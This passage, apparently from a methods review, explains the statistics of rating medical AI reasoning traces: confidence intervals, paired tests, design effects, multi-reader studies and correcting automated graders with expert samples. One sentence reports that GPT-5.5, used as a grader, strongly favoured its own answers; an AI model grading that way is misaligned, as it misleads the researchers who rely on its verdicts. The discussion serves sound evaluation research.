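High agreement shows that raters apply a similar standard, but that standard may be wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 traces contain a serious flaw. Five of the flaws are obvious, and the other 15 require specialist knowledge that neither rater has. Both raters fail the five traces with obvious flaws and pass the other 95. Their agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but the pass rate is 95% even though only 80% of the traces are sound.

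Jin and colleagues found some evidence that knowledge limits what raters notice. Across their nine specialty groups, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's traces, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Each group had different questions and only one physician, so differences between the specialties could explain part of the correlation. But if the link is real, two physicians with the same gap in their knowledge will tend to miss the same flaws, which will inflate their agreement.

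Shared information, like shared ignorance, can lead raters to agree on a wrong verdict. If the reference answer is wrong, raters who rely on it may all fail a sound trace. Adding raters with similar training and the same reference would not expose the error. A rater from another specialty might, but measured agreement could then fall even as the verdicts became more accurate.

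## How a pass rate is compared with a baseline

A pass rate depends on how hard the cases are and how strict the raters are, so it is difficult to interpret alone. Researchers have the same raters judge a baseline, ideally on the same cases. Any gap between the two pass rates should then come from differences between the systems or from chance.

The two versions of CARE in the human evaluation differed only in the coordinator, so the 8.2-point gap is evidence about replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in that role. It isn't evidence that CARE's pipeline improves reasoning, because both versions used the pipeline. Du and colleagues nonetheless credit the gap to their framework.

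GPT-4o was also a weak coordinator. CARE can run without a coordinator by answering each question three times with different visual aids and taking the majority answer. This version averaged 74.9% accuracy, against 73.3% with GPT-4o as coordinator. Du and colleagues explain that GPT-4o tended to change the answering model's answers too often. Raters might have preferred the coordinator-free traces to GPT-4o's as well, but they did not rate any coordinator-free traces.

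Other baselines would answer other questions. Du and colleagues used several of them to test accuracy, but not reasoning:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Accuracy, baseline against CARE |
|---|---|---|
| CARE with GPT-4o as coordinator | Is GPT-5 a better coordinator? | 73.3% against 77.5% |
| CARE without a coordinator | Does the coordinator help? | 74.9% against 77.5% |
| The answering model's base model, trained on the same data but used without the pipeline | Does the pipeline help? | 70.8% against 74.9% (CARE without a coordinator) |
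| GPT-5 alone | Is CARE better than the general model inside it? | 67.0% against 77.5% |
| A clinician's own written reasoning | Are the traces as sound as a clinician's? | Not measured |

The panel rated traces only for the comparison in the top row. Accuracy figures can't substitute for ratings in the other rows, because a system's answers can improve while its reasoning gets worse, as happened with Jiang and colleagues' student model.

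The most useful baseline for testing whether a method helps is the same model without the method. Someone choosing a system would care more about a comparison with a strong current model, because that is the realistic alternative. A current-model baseline goes out of date quickly, so a favourable result may not hold against the models available a year later.

The pass rate for clinicians' own reasoning is a realistic baseline. A rate of 82% looks mediocre beside 100%, but it would look quite good if the same raters passed only 85% of traces written by experienced radiologists. Mwaniki and colleagues' panel scored Kenyan clinicians' answers alongside the models' to make this kind of comparison. However, clinicians rarely write out every step, so researchers would have to pay them to do so. The clinicians would also have to use the AI system's format, or the raters would immediately recognise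 the human traces.

### Selecting the correct answers

Du and colleagues sampled 35 "correctly answered" cases but do not say which version had to answer correctly. The comparison is fair to both versions if both had to.

If only the GPT-5 version had to be correct, some of the GPT-4o traces probably ended in a wrong answer. The two overall accuracies imply that GPT-4o was wrong on at least 5% of the questions that the GPT-5 version got right, or about two cases in 35. If raters failed those two traces for their wrong answers, that alone could explain more than half of the gap.

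The researchers may instead have selected correct answers separately for each version. The two sets of cases could then differ in difficulty, because a weaker system tends to get only the easier questions right. In an invented example, a test has 60 easy and 40 hard questions. Two systems reason equally well, with 90% of each system's traces passing on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. Both systems answer all the easy questions correctly, but system A also gets 30 hard ones right, while system B gets only 10.

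- System A's pass rate is (54 + 18) ÷ 90 = 80%.
- System B's pass rate is (54 + 6) ÷ 70 = 86%.

System B looks better only because it failed the questions that are hardest to reason about. Larger samples don't fix this. Researchers have to compare the systems on the same cases, using either cases that both answered correctly or cases chosen without regard to whether the answers were correct.

### Confidence intervals for 35 cases

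Suppose both versions of CARE faced the same 35 cases and each trace received one verdict, with 29 passes for the GPT-5 version and 26 for the GPT-4o version. These counts give pass rates close to the published ones, but they are only illustrative because Du and colleagues have not published their case-level data.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true pass rate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain that rate. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With $\hat p$ as the observed pass rate, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, it is:

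$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 29 of 35, $\hat p$ is 0.829. The centre of the interval is 0.796 and the margin is 0.123, so the interval runs from about 67% to 92%. For 26 of 35 it runs from about 58% to 86%.

The textbook interval is simpler:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The textbook interval for 29 passes out of 35 is 70% to 95%, which is close to the Wilson interval, but the textbook method is unreliable for pass rates near 0% or 100%. If all 35 traces passed, the textbook interval would have zero width, implying certainty that the system never fails. The Wilson interval would be 90% to 100%.

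The two Wilson intervals overlap a lot, but overlap isn't a test of the difference between the two pass rates. The statistician Robert Newcombe devised a method that combines them into an interval for that difference. Here it runs from −11 to +27 percentage points, so the data would be compatible with a large advantage for GPT-5 or a moderate one for GPT-4o.

Newcombe's method treats the two sets of traces as unrelated, which is reasonable if the systems were given different cases. It is also the fallback when only the overall rates are public. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, provides separate unpaired tests for that situation.

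### Pairing and McNemar's test

If researchers test both systems on the same cases, they can compare the results case by case. This removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty, because a hard case is hard for both systems.

McNemar's test uses only the cases where the two systems got different verdicts. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, calls the other cases "uninformative", since two passes or two fails don't favour either system. If the systems were equally good, each differing case would be like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates how often such tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. *evalci* uses the exact version when fewer than 25 cases differ and an approximation when more do.

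With 29 and 26 passes, the GPT-5 version must win three more of the differing cases than it loses. The overall rates don't show how many cases differed. Three of the possibilities are:

| Only GPT-5 version passes | Only GPT-4o version passes | Both pass | Both fail | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 26 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 23 | 3 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 0.61 |

The top row is the most favourable to GPT-5. Even if all three differing cases favoured the GPT-5 version, two equally good systems would produce a split this lopsided, in either direction, with probability 2 × (½)³ = 0.25.

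By convention, researchers call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05. The exact test needs at least six differing cases to reach that level, and with six, all must favour the same system. Six cases out of 35 is a gap of 17 points, so a gap of about 8 points could never be significant with 35 shared cases and one verdict per case. The two coordinators may still differ in quality, but a comparison this small couldn't tell them apart.

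The test also assumes that the cases are independent. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on their authority, applies it to 45 pairs of scenarios for each model. Its main analysis keeps the models separate, because counting the same scenarios again for every model would make *p* too small. Counting several raters' verdicts on one trace as separate cases would also make *p* too small.

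### Current advice for small samples

Three recent papers cover the statistics of small or close comparisons between language models. None involves panels of clinicians, but the calculations are the same for any pass/fail verdict.

The most common way to calculate error bars, including the textbook interval, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of a large sample follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated data sets with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones performed well at every size.

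*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a broader set of simulations with 15 to 100 items, including samples from real test results. On the simulated data, which included true pass rates from 2% to 98%, the textbook interval for 30 items contained the true rate only 80% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval.

Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the study's data. With 30 paired items, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true gap in only 76% of simulations. Intervals from Bonett and Price's method, which adds a small correction to the counts of differing cases, contained it in 98%. For the illustrative CARE counts, that method gives an interval of −3 to +20 points if the differing cases split 3–0, and −14 to +30 points if they split 9–6.

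The papers differ on the best interval for a paired gap. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. Arawjo found that in its worst simulated setting this method contained the true gap 89% of the time, compared with 92% for Bonett and Price's method. Choosing between these two methods matters much less than avoiding the textbook and bootstrap intervals.

For a paired test, Arawjo recommends a version of McNemar's test called mid-*p*, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The 3–0 split then has a *p* of 0.125 instead of 0.25, still far from significant. In the simulations, mid-*p* gave false alarms 1.9% of the time, well under the permitted 5%. It detected 33% of the real differences, which were small to moderate, compared with 28% for the exact test. Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

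Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asks whether a test set is large enough for the gap that researchers report. If $\delta$ is the gap and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the case-by-case differences, the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap is approximately:

$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

The "resolution ratio" is the actual number of cases divided by *N\**, and a gap is unresolved if the ratio is below 1. For the illustrative CARE counts, *N\** is about 84 if the differing cases split 3–0, which gives a ratio of about 0.4, and about 450 if they split 9–6, which gives about 0.08. These figures are rough because the formula relies on the same bell-curve approximation that fails in small samples. Kotawala checked the formula with 500 simulated cases and on large public benchmarks.

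Close rankings can remain unsettled even with large test sets. Kotawala compared five models on four benchmarks and found that 11 of the 40 gaps between pairs of models were unresolved, including every gap of two points or less. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved. One gap on another benchmark had a *p* of 0.049 by the approximate McNemar test and 0.054 by the exact one, so whether it counted as significant depended on the software. Kotawala notes that an unresolved gap does not prove that two models are equal.

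### Two physicians and 12 pairs of traces

The comparison in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* is better matched than CARE's but even smaller. In its system, copies of a language model play different medical specialists and discuss a case. Each specialist changes a finding, for example by removing a symptom, and checks how much the probability of a diagnosis falls. The baseline was the same language model with a single instruction to reason step by step, so the comparison tests the effect of the whole method.

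The team used two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and the medical model m1, and three sets of cases. For each combination of model and case set, they randomly chose one case that both methods had diagnosed correctly and one that both had got wrong. This gave 12 pairs in which neither method could win simply by having more right answers.

Two licensed physicians independently judged all 12 pairs. They could see the correct diagnosis but did not know which method or model had produced each trace. For each trace, they answered yes or no to the first four questions in the table below and scored it from 1 to 5 on efficiency, logic, the handling of alternative diagnoses, the explanation of the final diagnosis, and usefulness to a clinician. Finally, they chose which trace in each pair inspired more confidence, or called them equal.

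The new method did better overall. With two physicians and 12 pairs, there were 24 verdicts on each question:

| Question | Verdicts for the new method |
|---|---|
| Contains a factual error | 9 of 24 |
| Cites a finding not in the case | 4 of 24 |
| Contains a potentially harmful failure | 2 of 24 |
| Identifies the key findings | 19 of 24 |
| Inspires more confidence than the baseline | 16 of 24 |

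The physicians had more confidence in the baseline in four of the 24 verdicts and called the traces equal in the other four. They also marked seven incorrect claims about causes in the baseline's traces and four in the new method's.

Some of these differences rest on very few verdicts. The published agreement figures imply that the baseline had either 11 or 13 factual-error verdicts, two or four more than the new method had. They also imply that one physician reported both of the new method's potentially harmful failures while the other reported none. Each physician judged some of the new method's traces incomplete, but never the same trace.

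The preference for the new method is clearer, but it also looks stronger than it is. A coin-toss test on 16 preferences against four gives a *p* of about 0.01. That test treats the 20 verdicts as independent, but they come from at most 12 pairs. With one verdict per pair in the same proportions, the split would be eight to two, with two ties, and *p* would be about 0.11. The physicians made the same choice on only six of the 12 pairs.

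The choice of baseline matters here too. With Llama, the step-by-step instruction had the lowest average accuracy of the eight alternatives that the team tested, at 25.8%. Giving the model five worked examples raised that to 35.4%, close to the new method's 39.0%. Nobody rated the traces from that stronger baseline. (With m1, the step-by-step instruction was nearly as accurate as the best alternative.)

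The two physicians have the same initials as two of the paper's authors. They were blinded, but the style of the traces may have revealed which method produced them. The team condensed the specialists' discussion into a final trace before showing it to the physicians, who described the baseline's traces as verbose and repetitive, so their preference may partly reflect good summarizing. The team could have tested this by summarizing the baseline's traces too.

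The study supports the modest conclusion that two physicians usually had more confidence in the new method's traces than in those from a simple prompt, even when both led to the same kind of result. That is a good reason to run a larger study. The error rates don't estimate how often the system would make mistakes in practice, because the team deliberately set the share of wrong diagnoses at half. The team also acknowledges that 12 pairs can't represent the full range of clinical cases.

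### Side-by-side or separate rating

CARE's raters marked each trace True or False on its own. The physicians in the 12-pair study also chose between two traces, which is often easier because a rater can pick the better trace without a fixed standard for how bad an error must be. Strict and lenient raters can agree on a preference even if one would fail both traces and the other would pass both. A choice can also show improvements too small to turn a fail into a pass.

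A preference is only relative, so a system can win every comparison against a poor baseline and still be unsafe to rely on. The physicians usually had more confidence in the new method, yet more than a third of their verdicts on its traces reported a factual error. Showing traces side by side also makes differences in length and style more obvious, which can influence the choice and make it harder to hide which system wrote each trace. Researchers should at least randomize which trace appears on the left and allow ties.

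To produce a pass rate, raters must judge each trace separately, so they should see only one at a time. In the 12-pair study, the physicians could see both traces while they looked for errors, so a very bad trace may have made its partner look better. Researchers who want both a pass rate and a side-by-side comparison can collect the pass/fail verdicts first, keeping the two traces for each case well apart in the rating order, and show the pairs together only after those verdicts are final.

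## How many raters and cases are needed

The precision of a pass rate depends separately on the number of cases and the number of raters, so a study can have plenty of one and too few of the other. If each of CARE's nine raters judged all 35 cases, they gave 315 verdicts on each version of the system. A tenth rater would have added 35 verdicts but no new cases.

### Three sources of chance error

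The pass rate from one study differs by chance from the rate that unlimited cases and raters would give. The sample may contain unusually easy cases, the panel may contain unusually strict raters, and a rater may react to a particular case in a way that neither of these explains. If *R* raters each judge the same *N* cases, the variance of the pass rate is:

$$\text{Var}(\text{pass rate}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NR}$$

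The case variance measures how much the chance of a pass differs from case to case, and the rater variance measures how much raters differ in overall strictness. The remainder covers all other variation, including lapses of attention. The square root of the total is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the pass rate.

More raters can't replace more cases, or the reverse, because adding raters doesn't change the case term and adding cases doesn't change the rater term.

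Suppose the three variances are 0.06, 0.0075 and 0.08. These values are invented, but their sum, 0.1475, is about the variance of a single verdict when the pass rate is 82%. The rater variance, 0.0075, is 5% of the total, roughly twice the share that Borgohain and Mariathas found among HealthBench's physicians. With that variance, a typical rater's long-run pass rate is about 9 percentage points above or below the average.

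| Cases | Raters | Verdicts | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 9 | 315 | ±10.4 points |
| 35 | 90 | 3,150 | ±8.4 points |
| 350 | 9 | 3,150 | ±6.3 points |
| 350 | 90 | 31,500 | ±3.1 points |

For a study the size of CARE's, extra cases help more than extra raters, but that would change if the raters differed more in strictness. Even an unlimited number of raters would leave a margin of about 8 points with 35 cases, while unlimited cases would reduce it to nearly 6 with nine raters.

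A study with a single rater can't estimate rater variance, so its confidence interval can only describe how that one person would judge other cases.

### What 315 verdicts are worth

Verdicts on the same case tend to be alike because the raters are all reading the same trace. Another verdict on a case that has already been rated therefore adds less information than a verdict on a new one. The within-case correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike verdicts on the same case are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts on different cases, and 1 if the raters always agree.

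With *m* verdicts per case, the design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative.

Du and colleagues reported pass rates of 82.14% and 73.94%. If each rate is based on 315 verdicts (the published percentages don't quite fit that number), an ordinary test that treats the verdicts as independent gives a *p* of about 0.01, which looks like good evidence for GPT-5. But with nine verdicts per case and a within-case correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.4 = 4.2. The 315 verdicts then provide only as much information as 75 independent ones, and *p* rises to about 0.2.

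The correlation for CARE's raters is unknown. A value of 0.4 is reasonable because kappa and the within-case correlation are nearly the same for pass/fail verdicts, and HealthBench's physicians had a kappa of just under 0.4. Other values give:

| Within-case correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 315 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 175 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 121 | 0.12 |
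| 0.4 | 4.2 | 75 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 54 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 35 | 0.41 |

The gap stops being significant once the correlation exceeds about 0.08. The correlation will almost certainly be higher than that if raters can tell good traces from bad ones, because they will tend to fail the same traces. A correlation near zero would leave the gap significant, but would also suggest that the verdicts had little to do with the traces.

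This calculation leaves out two things, the first of which is pairing. If both versions answered the same 35 cases, some of the variation in case difficulty cancels out of the gap between them. *p* would be about 0.1 if the versions shared half of the case variance, and below 0.05 if they shared more than about 70%.

The calculation also ignores rater variance, which makes verdicts from the same person correlated. A rater's general strictness cancels out if the same people judge both versions, but a rater may also prefer one coordinator's style. Such preferences add uncertainty about what other raters would think.

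### How many cases a comparison needs

Researchers can work out the necessary number of cases in advance. They choose the smallest gap worth detecting and the power they want, which is the chance of getting a significant result if the gap is real. For 80% power with one verdict per case and different cases for each system, the number of cases per system is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

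For true pass rates of 82.14% and 73.94%, *n* is about 400 cases per system. The gap is squared in the formula, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. Detecting a gap of 20 points, such as 82% against 62%, takes about 75 per system.

Collecting several verdicts per case reduces the number of cases but increases the work. With a within-case correlation of 0.4:

| Verdicts per case | Cases per system | Verdicts per system |
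|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 240 | 720 |
| 9 | 187 | 1,680 |

Testing both versions on the same cases can further reduce the number needed. For the illustrative CARE counts, Kotawala's paired formula gave between 84 and 450 cases, depending on how often the two versions received different verdicts. A pilot study is the best way to estimate that rate.

Without pairing, a study with 35 cases and nine verdicts per case would have about a 23% chance of detecting CARE's gap, if the gap were real. Significant results from small studies also tend to overstate the true gap. With the equivalent of 75 independent verdicts per version, a gap has to reach about 13 points to be significant, so a significant result would overstate a true gap of 8 points.

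### No failures in 35 cases

For serious errors, researchers may want to show that the error is rare rather than compare two rates. Suppose a panel finds no dangerous advice in 35 traces. If the true rate of dangerous traces is *q*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *q*)³⁵. That chance is 5% when *q* is 8.2%, so researchers can't rule out a true rate of about 8%, or one in 12.

(The Wilson interval for 35 passes out of 35, mentioned earlier, allowed a failure rate of 10%. It was a two-sided interval, and this bound is one-sided.)

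If no case fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, researchers need 299 cases without a failure, and for 0.1% they need nearly 3,000. Having nine raters pass the same 35 traces doesn't improve the bound, because the system still had only 35 chances to fail. The bound also assumes that the panel would have recognized a dangerous trace.

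### Multi-reader, multi-case studies

Medical imaging has an established method for studies in which both the cases and the people judging them are samples. In a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, several clinicians, called readers, interpret the same set of images using each of two or more technologies. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease and a similar number without it. Some studies are much larger, such as *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, which had 17 radiologists and 500 cases. By these standards, CARE has a normal number of raters, at nine, but few cases, at 35.

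Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, explain the most widely used analysis. Researchers calculate a performance score for each reader with each technology. This is often the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. The model for reader *j* using technology *i* is:

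$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *τ* is the effect of the technology, and *R* is the reader's general skill. The term *τR* allows a technology to help some readers more than others. The errors, *ε*, are correlated because the readers all interpret the same cases.

The same reasoning applies to a gap between two systems' pass rates if every rater judges every case under both systems:

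$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{case}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{system} \times \text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NR}\right)$$

The general difficulty of the cases and the general strictness of the raters cancel out. The remaining terms are the variation in the gap from case to case, its variation from rater to rater, and a residual.

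Hillis and Schartz illustrate the method with a study of two kinds of MRI for detecting a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. Five radiologists read images from 114 patients, and the average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897. The difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.0517). Hillis and Schartz then used the data to plan a similar study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Six readers would need 170 cases and five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough, because adding cases does not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between readers.

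Researchers also have to say who and what their conclusion covers:

- If they treat both readers and cases as random samples, it extends to similar readers and similar cases.
- If they treat the readers as fixed, it extends to new cases but only as judged by those particular readers.
- If they treat the cases as fixed, it extends to new readers but only for those particular cases.

Treating the readers as fixed takes considerably fewer cases, but the conclusions then apply only to those readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general. They advise treating the readers as fixed when there are fewer than four. By that advice, the ratings in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* can only show what its two physicians think of the system's traces.

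Studies of medical AI already use this method. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, treated both readers and cases as random. Researchers could apply the method to trace ratings with little change, since Hillis and Schartz's software accepts simple proportions such as sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader identifies. In imaging studies, though, a biopsy or another reference usually establishes whether the reader was right. In a study of traces, the raters' verdicts are the measurement, so an MRMC analysis can show that a pass rate is stable but not that the passes are correct.

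In the guidance mentioned earlier, the FDA recommends MRMC studies and notes that, for a given number of cases, statistical power is greatest when every reader interprets every case. It advises manufacturers to justify the number of readers and cases on statistical and clinical grounds, and to fix the analysis in advance. Their confidence intervals should account for variation among readers and cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty in the reference answers. Both arms of the study should use the same cases, or at least cases from the same population. Most of this advice would suit a study like CARE's.

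A study's stated power isn't enough to justify its size unless readers can check the calculation. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* compared AI models with doctors on archived images of a nerve block in heart-surgery patients. The study's protocol put its power above 90% but omitted the assumptions needed to check that figure. The main comparison had 115 cases, of which only 29 were negative. One expert correctly identified 65.5% of the negatives, with a confidence interval from 47% to 80%. A result that depends on a small subgroup can be imprecise even when the total number of cases is much larger.

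### More items or more raters per item

A panel with time for 315 verdicts could judge 35 traces nine times each or 315 traces once each. Researchers who have studied this choice give conflicting advice.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found that for the same total number of ratings, studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice. They had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators for each document. They then simulated thousands of smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and measured stability by how often a repeat study preserved the significant differences found in the original.

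The English-to-German rankings were also about twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when assignments were unrestricted.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted a simulator to ratings of offensive and toxic social media posts, then compared a near-perfect model with a slightly distorted copy. For many measures, 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few to tell the two apart reliably. With 1,000 items, their main measure needed at least 25 ratings per item. When the total number of ratings was fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could work better than collecting fewer.

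The simulator treated every rating as coming from a different person, a limitation the team acknowledges. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) removed this limitation in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real data that tracked each rater across items. One data set had 350 conversations, all rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it took this into account. In a set of toxic comments that raters had judged in batches of 20, accounting for who gave each rating raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

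Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their results don't always support this. For accuracy, the best design used 40 ratings per conversation in the safety data but only one per comment in the toxicity data.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score, and errors in individual ratings tend to cancel out when averaged over many items. The variance formula also favors spreading verdicts over more cases, because if the panel and the total number of verdicts are fixed, each new case shrinks the case term and leaves the remainder term unchanged.

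Homan and colleagues mainly measured how far a model's response to each item was from the average human response. They assumed that people legitimately differ about what is offensive, so the spread of opinion was part of what the model had to match. When an item has few ratings, its human average is unreliable. This inflates the measured error of both good and bad models, and adding items doesn't remove the inflation.

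The raters and tasks differed too. Riley and colleagues used trained professionals and had at most three ratings per item, so they could not test 25 or 100. They also warn that their advice may not suit non-experts.

A pass rate for reasoning traces is normally a plain average, so the argument for more cases is stronger here. With the invented variances from earlier, 35 cases each judged by all nine raters give a margin of ±10.4 points. If each rater instead judges a separate set of 35 cases, the 315 verdicts give a margin of ±7.0 points for the same amount of work. The advice changes if researchers decide by majority vote whether a trace passes, because the result for each trace then depends on how many people judged it.

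Judging every trace only once would leave no way to measure agreement between raters. A sensible compromise is to have three raters judge 25 of the traces and one rater judge each of another 240, which also takes 315 verdicts. When two systems are compared, the same rater should judge both systems' traces for a case.

### Automated graders with expert reference steps

Few panels can judge 400 cases, so researchers often use automated graders. The experts can then write the grading standard or check a sample of the automated grades.

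Zhou and colleagues wrote a standard for their test, MedThink-Bench, by listing the reasoning steps for every question. The test has 500 questions that need several steps of reasoning, drawn from ten existing data sets. Ten medical experts annotated them. Two physicians worked on each question independently, and a third decided when they disagreed.

The automated grader, GPT-4o-mini, read a model's trace and marked each step on the list as supported or not. The score was the share of steps supported. In one example, a model named the wrong bacterium as the cause of a hospital patient's pneumonia. It still scored two out of three because it had recognized that the infection was bacterial and that the patient had probably caught it in hospital.

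Without the reference steps, as mentioned earlier, the grader's scores correlated only weakly with the experts'. They were also far too generous:

| | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.453 | 0.759 |
| Grader with reference steps | 0.482 | 0.769 |
| Grader without reference steps | 0.823 | 0.907 |

Reference steps don't make every grader reliable. Seven larger or more capable models gave one set of traces average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, while three small Llama models gave the same traces averages between 0.704 and 0.891. Rewording the instructions to GPT-4o-mini had a much smaller effect, and its scores stayed between 0.538 and 0.567.

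The main strength of this design is that experts write the steps once, and a grader can then use them to score any number of new models. But the people who annotated the questions also took part in the expert scoring, so some of the agreement may reflect their shared view of what a good answer contains.

### How much graders differ

A grader can also be accurate on one task and far off on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to clinical answers in seven earlier studies, then had three leading models score answers using the same published criteria. On one set of diagnostic cases, the physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. Claude was the harshest of the three models on another set of cases and more lenient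 than the physicians on a third, so no single correction would fix its scores.

Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on physician scores from 2 to 46 cases per task, which raised its agreement with physicians on the diagnostic cases from 46% to 61%. Agreement between physicians was 67%. The trained model also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human scoring. But a grader trained this way learns the habits of a particular panel, and the team suspect that it picked up some of the physicians' leniency.

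*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had language models repeat comparisons made by medical specialists. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best but not about the order of the others, and they reported larger differences. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the specialists'. However, Buckley and colleagues found no consistent self-preference in the models they tested, so researchers need to check for it in each study.

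### Correcting a grader with a small panel

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of expert verdicts to correct an automated grader's pass rate. The grader judges a large set of traces, and experts judge a random sample of them. The difference between the grader's and experts' pass rates on that sample estimates the grader's bias, which researchers subtract from its pass rate on the remaining traces.

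Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for pass/fail verdicts. Let *G* be the grader's pass rate on the traces that it alone judges. On the traces that both judge, let *g* be the grader's pass rate and *e* the experts'. Then:

$$\text{corrected pass rate} = G - (g - e)$$

Take an invented study with 1,000 traces. Experts judge 100 of them, chosen at random, and the grader's verdicts on those 100 compare as follows:

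| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 78 | 7 |
| Grader fails | 1 | 14 |

The grader passes 85 of these traces and the experts pass 79, so the grader's pass rate is 6 points too high. The grader passes 86% of the other 900 traces, so the corrected pass rate is 86 − 6 = 80%.

| Method | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 900 traces | 86% | 84% to 88% |
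| Experts alone, 100 traces | 79% | 71% to 87% |
| PPI | 80% | 74% to 86% |

The grader's own interval is the narrowest, but it is centred on a biased estimate. The PPI interval is about a quarter narrower than the interval from the expert verdicts alone. With PPI, the 100 expert verdicts give about as much precision as 185 would without it.

The gain depends on how well the grader matches the experts case by case. If it had passed 14 traces that the experts failed and failed 4 that they passed, it would still have agreed with them on 82 of 100. But the corrected rate would have been slightly less precise than a rate based on the experts' verdicts alone. A refinement called PPI++ prevents most of this loss by giving a poor grader less weight. In the original example, it makes the 100 expert verdicts worth about 200, up from about 185.

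An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the share of expert-approved traces that the grader passes and the share of expert-rejected traces that it fails. In the example it gives 80.5%, almost the same answer, but the second share is estimated from only the 21 traces that the experts rejected. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that PPI has a smaller variance in large samples.

### The limits of the correction

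Arawjo gives practical rules for small studies. With *ρ²* as the squared correlation between the grader's and the experts' verdicts, *m* expert verdicts out of *N* traces in total are worth about:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

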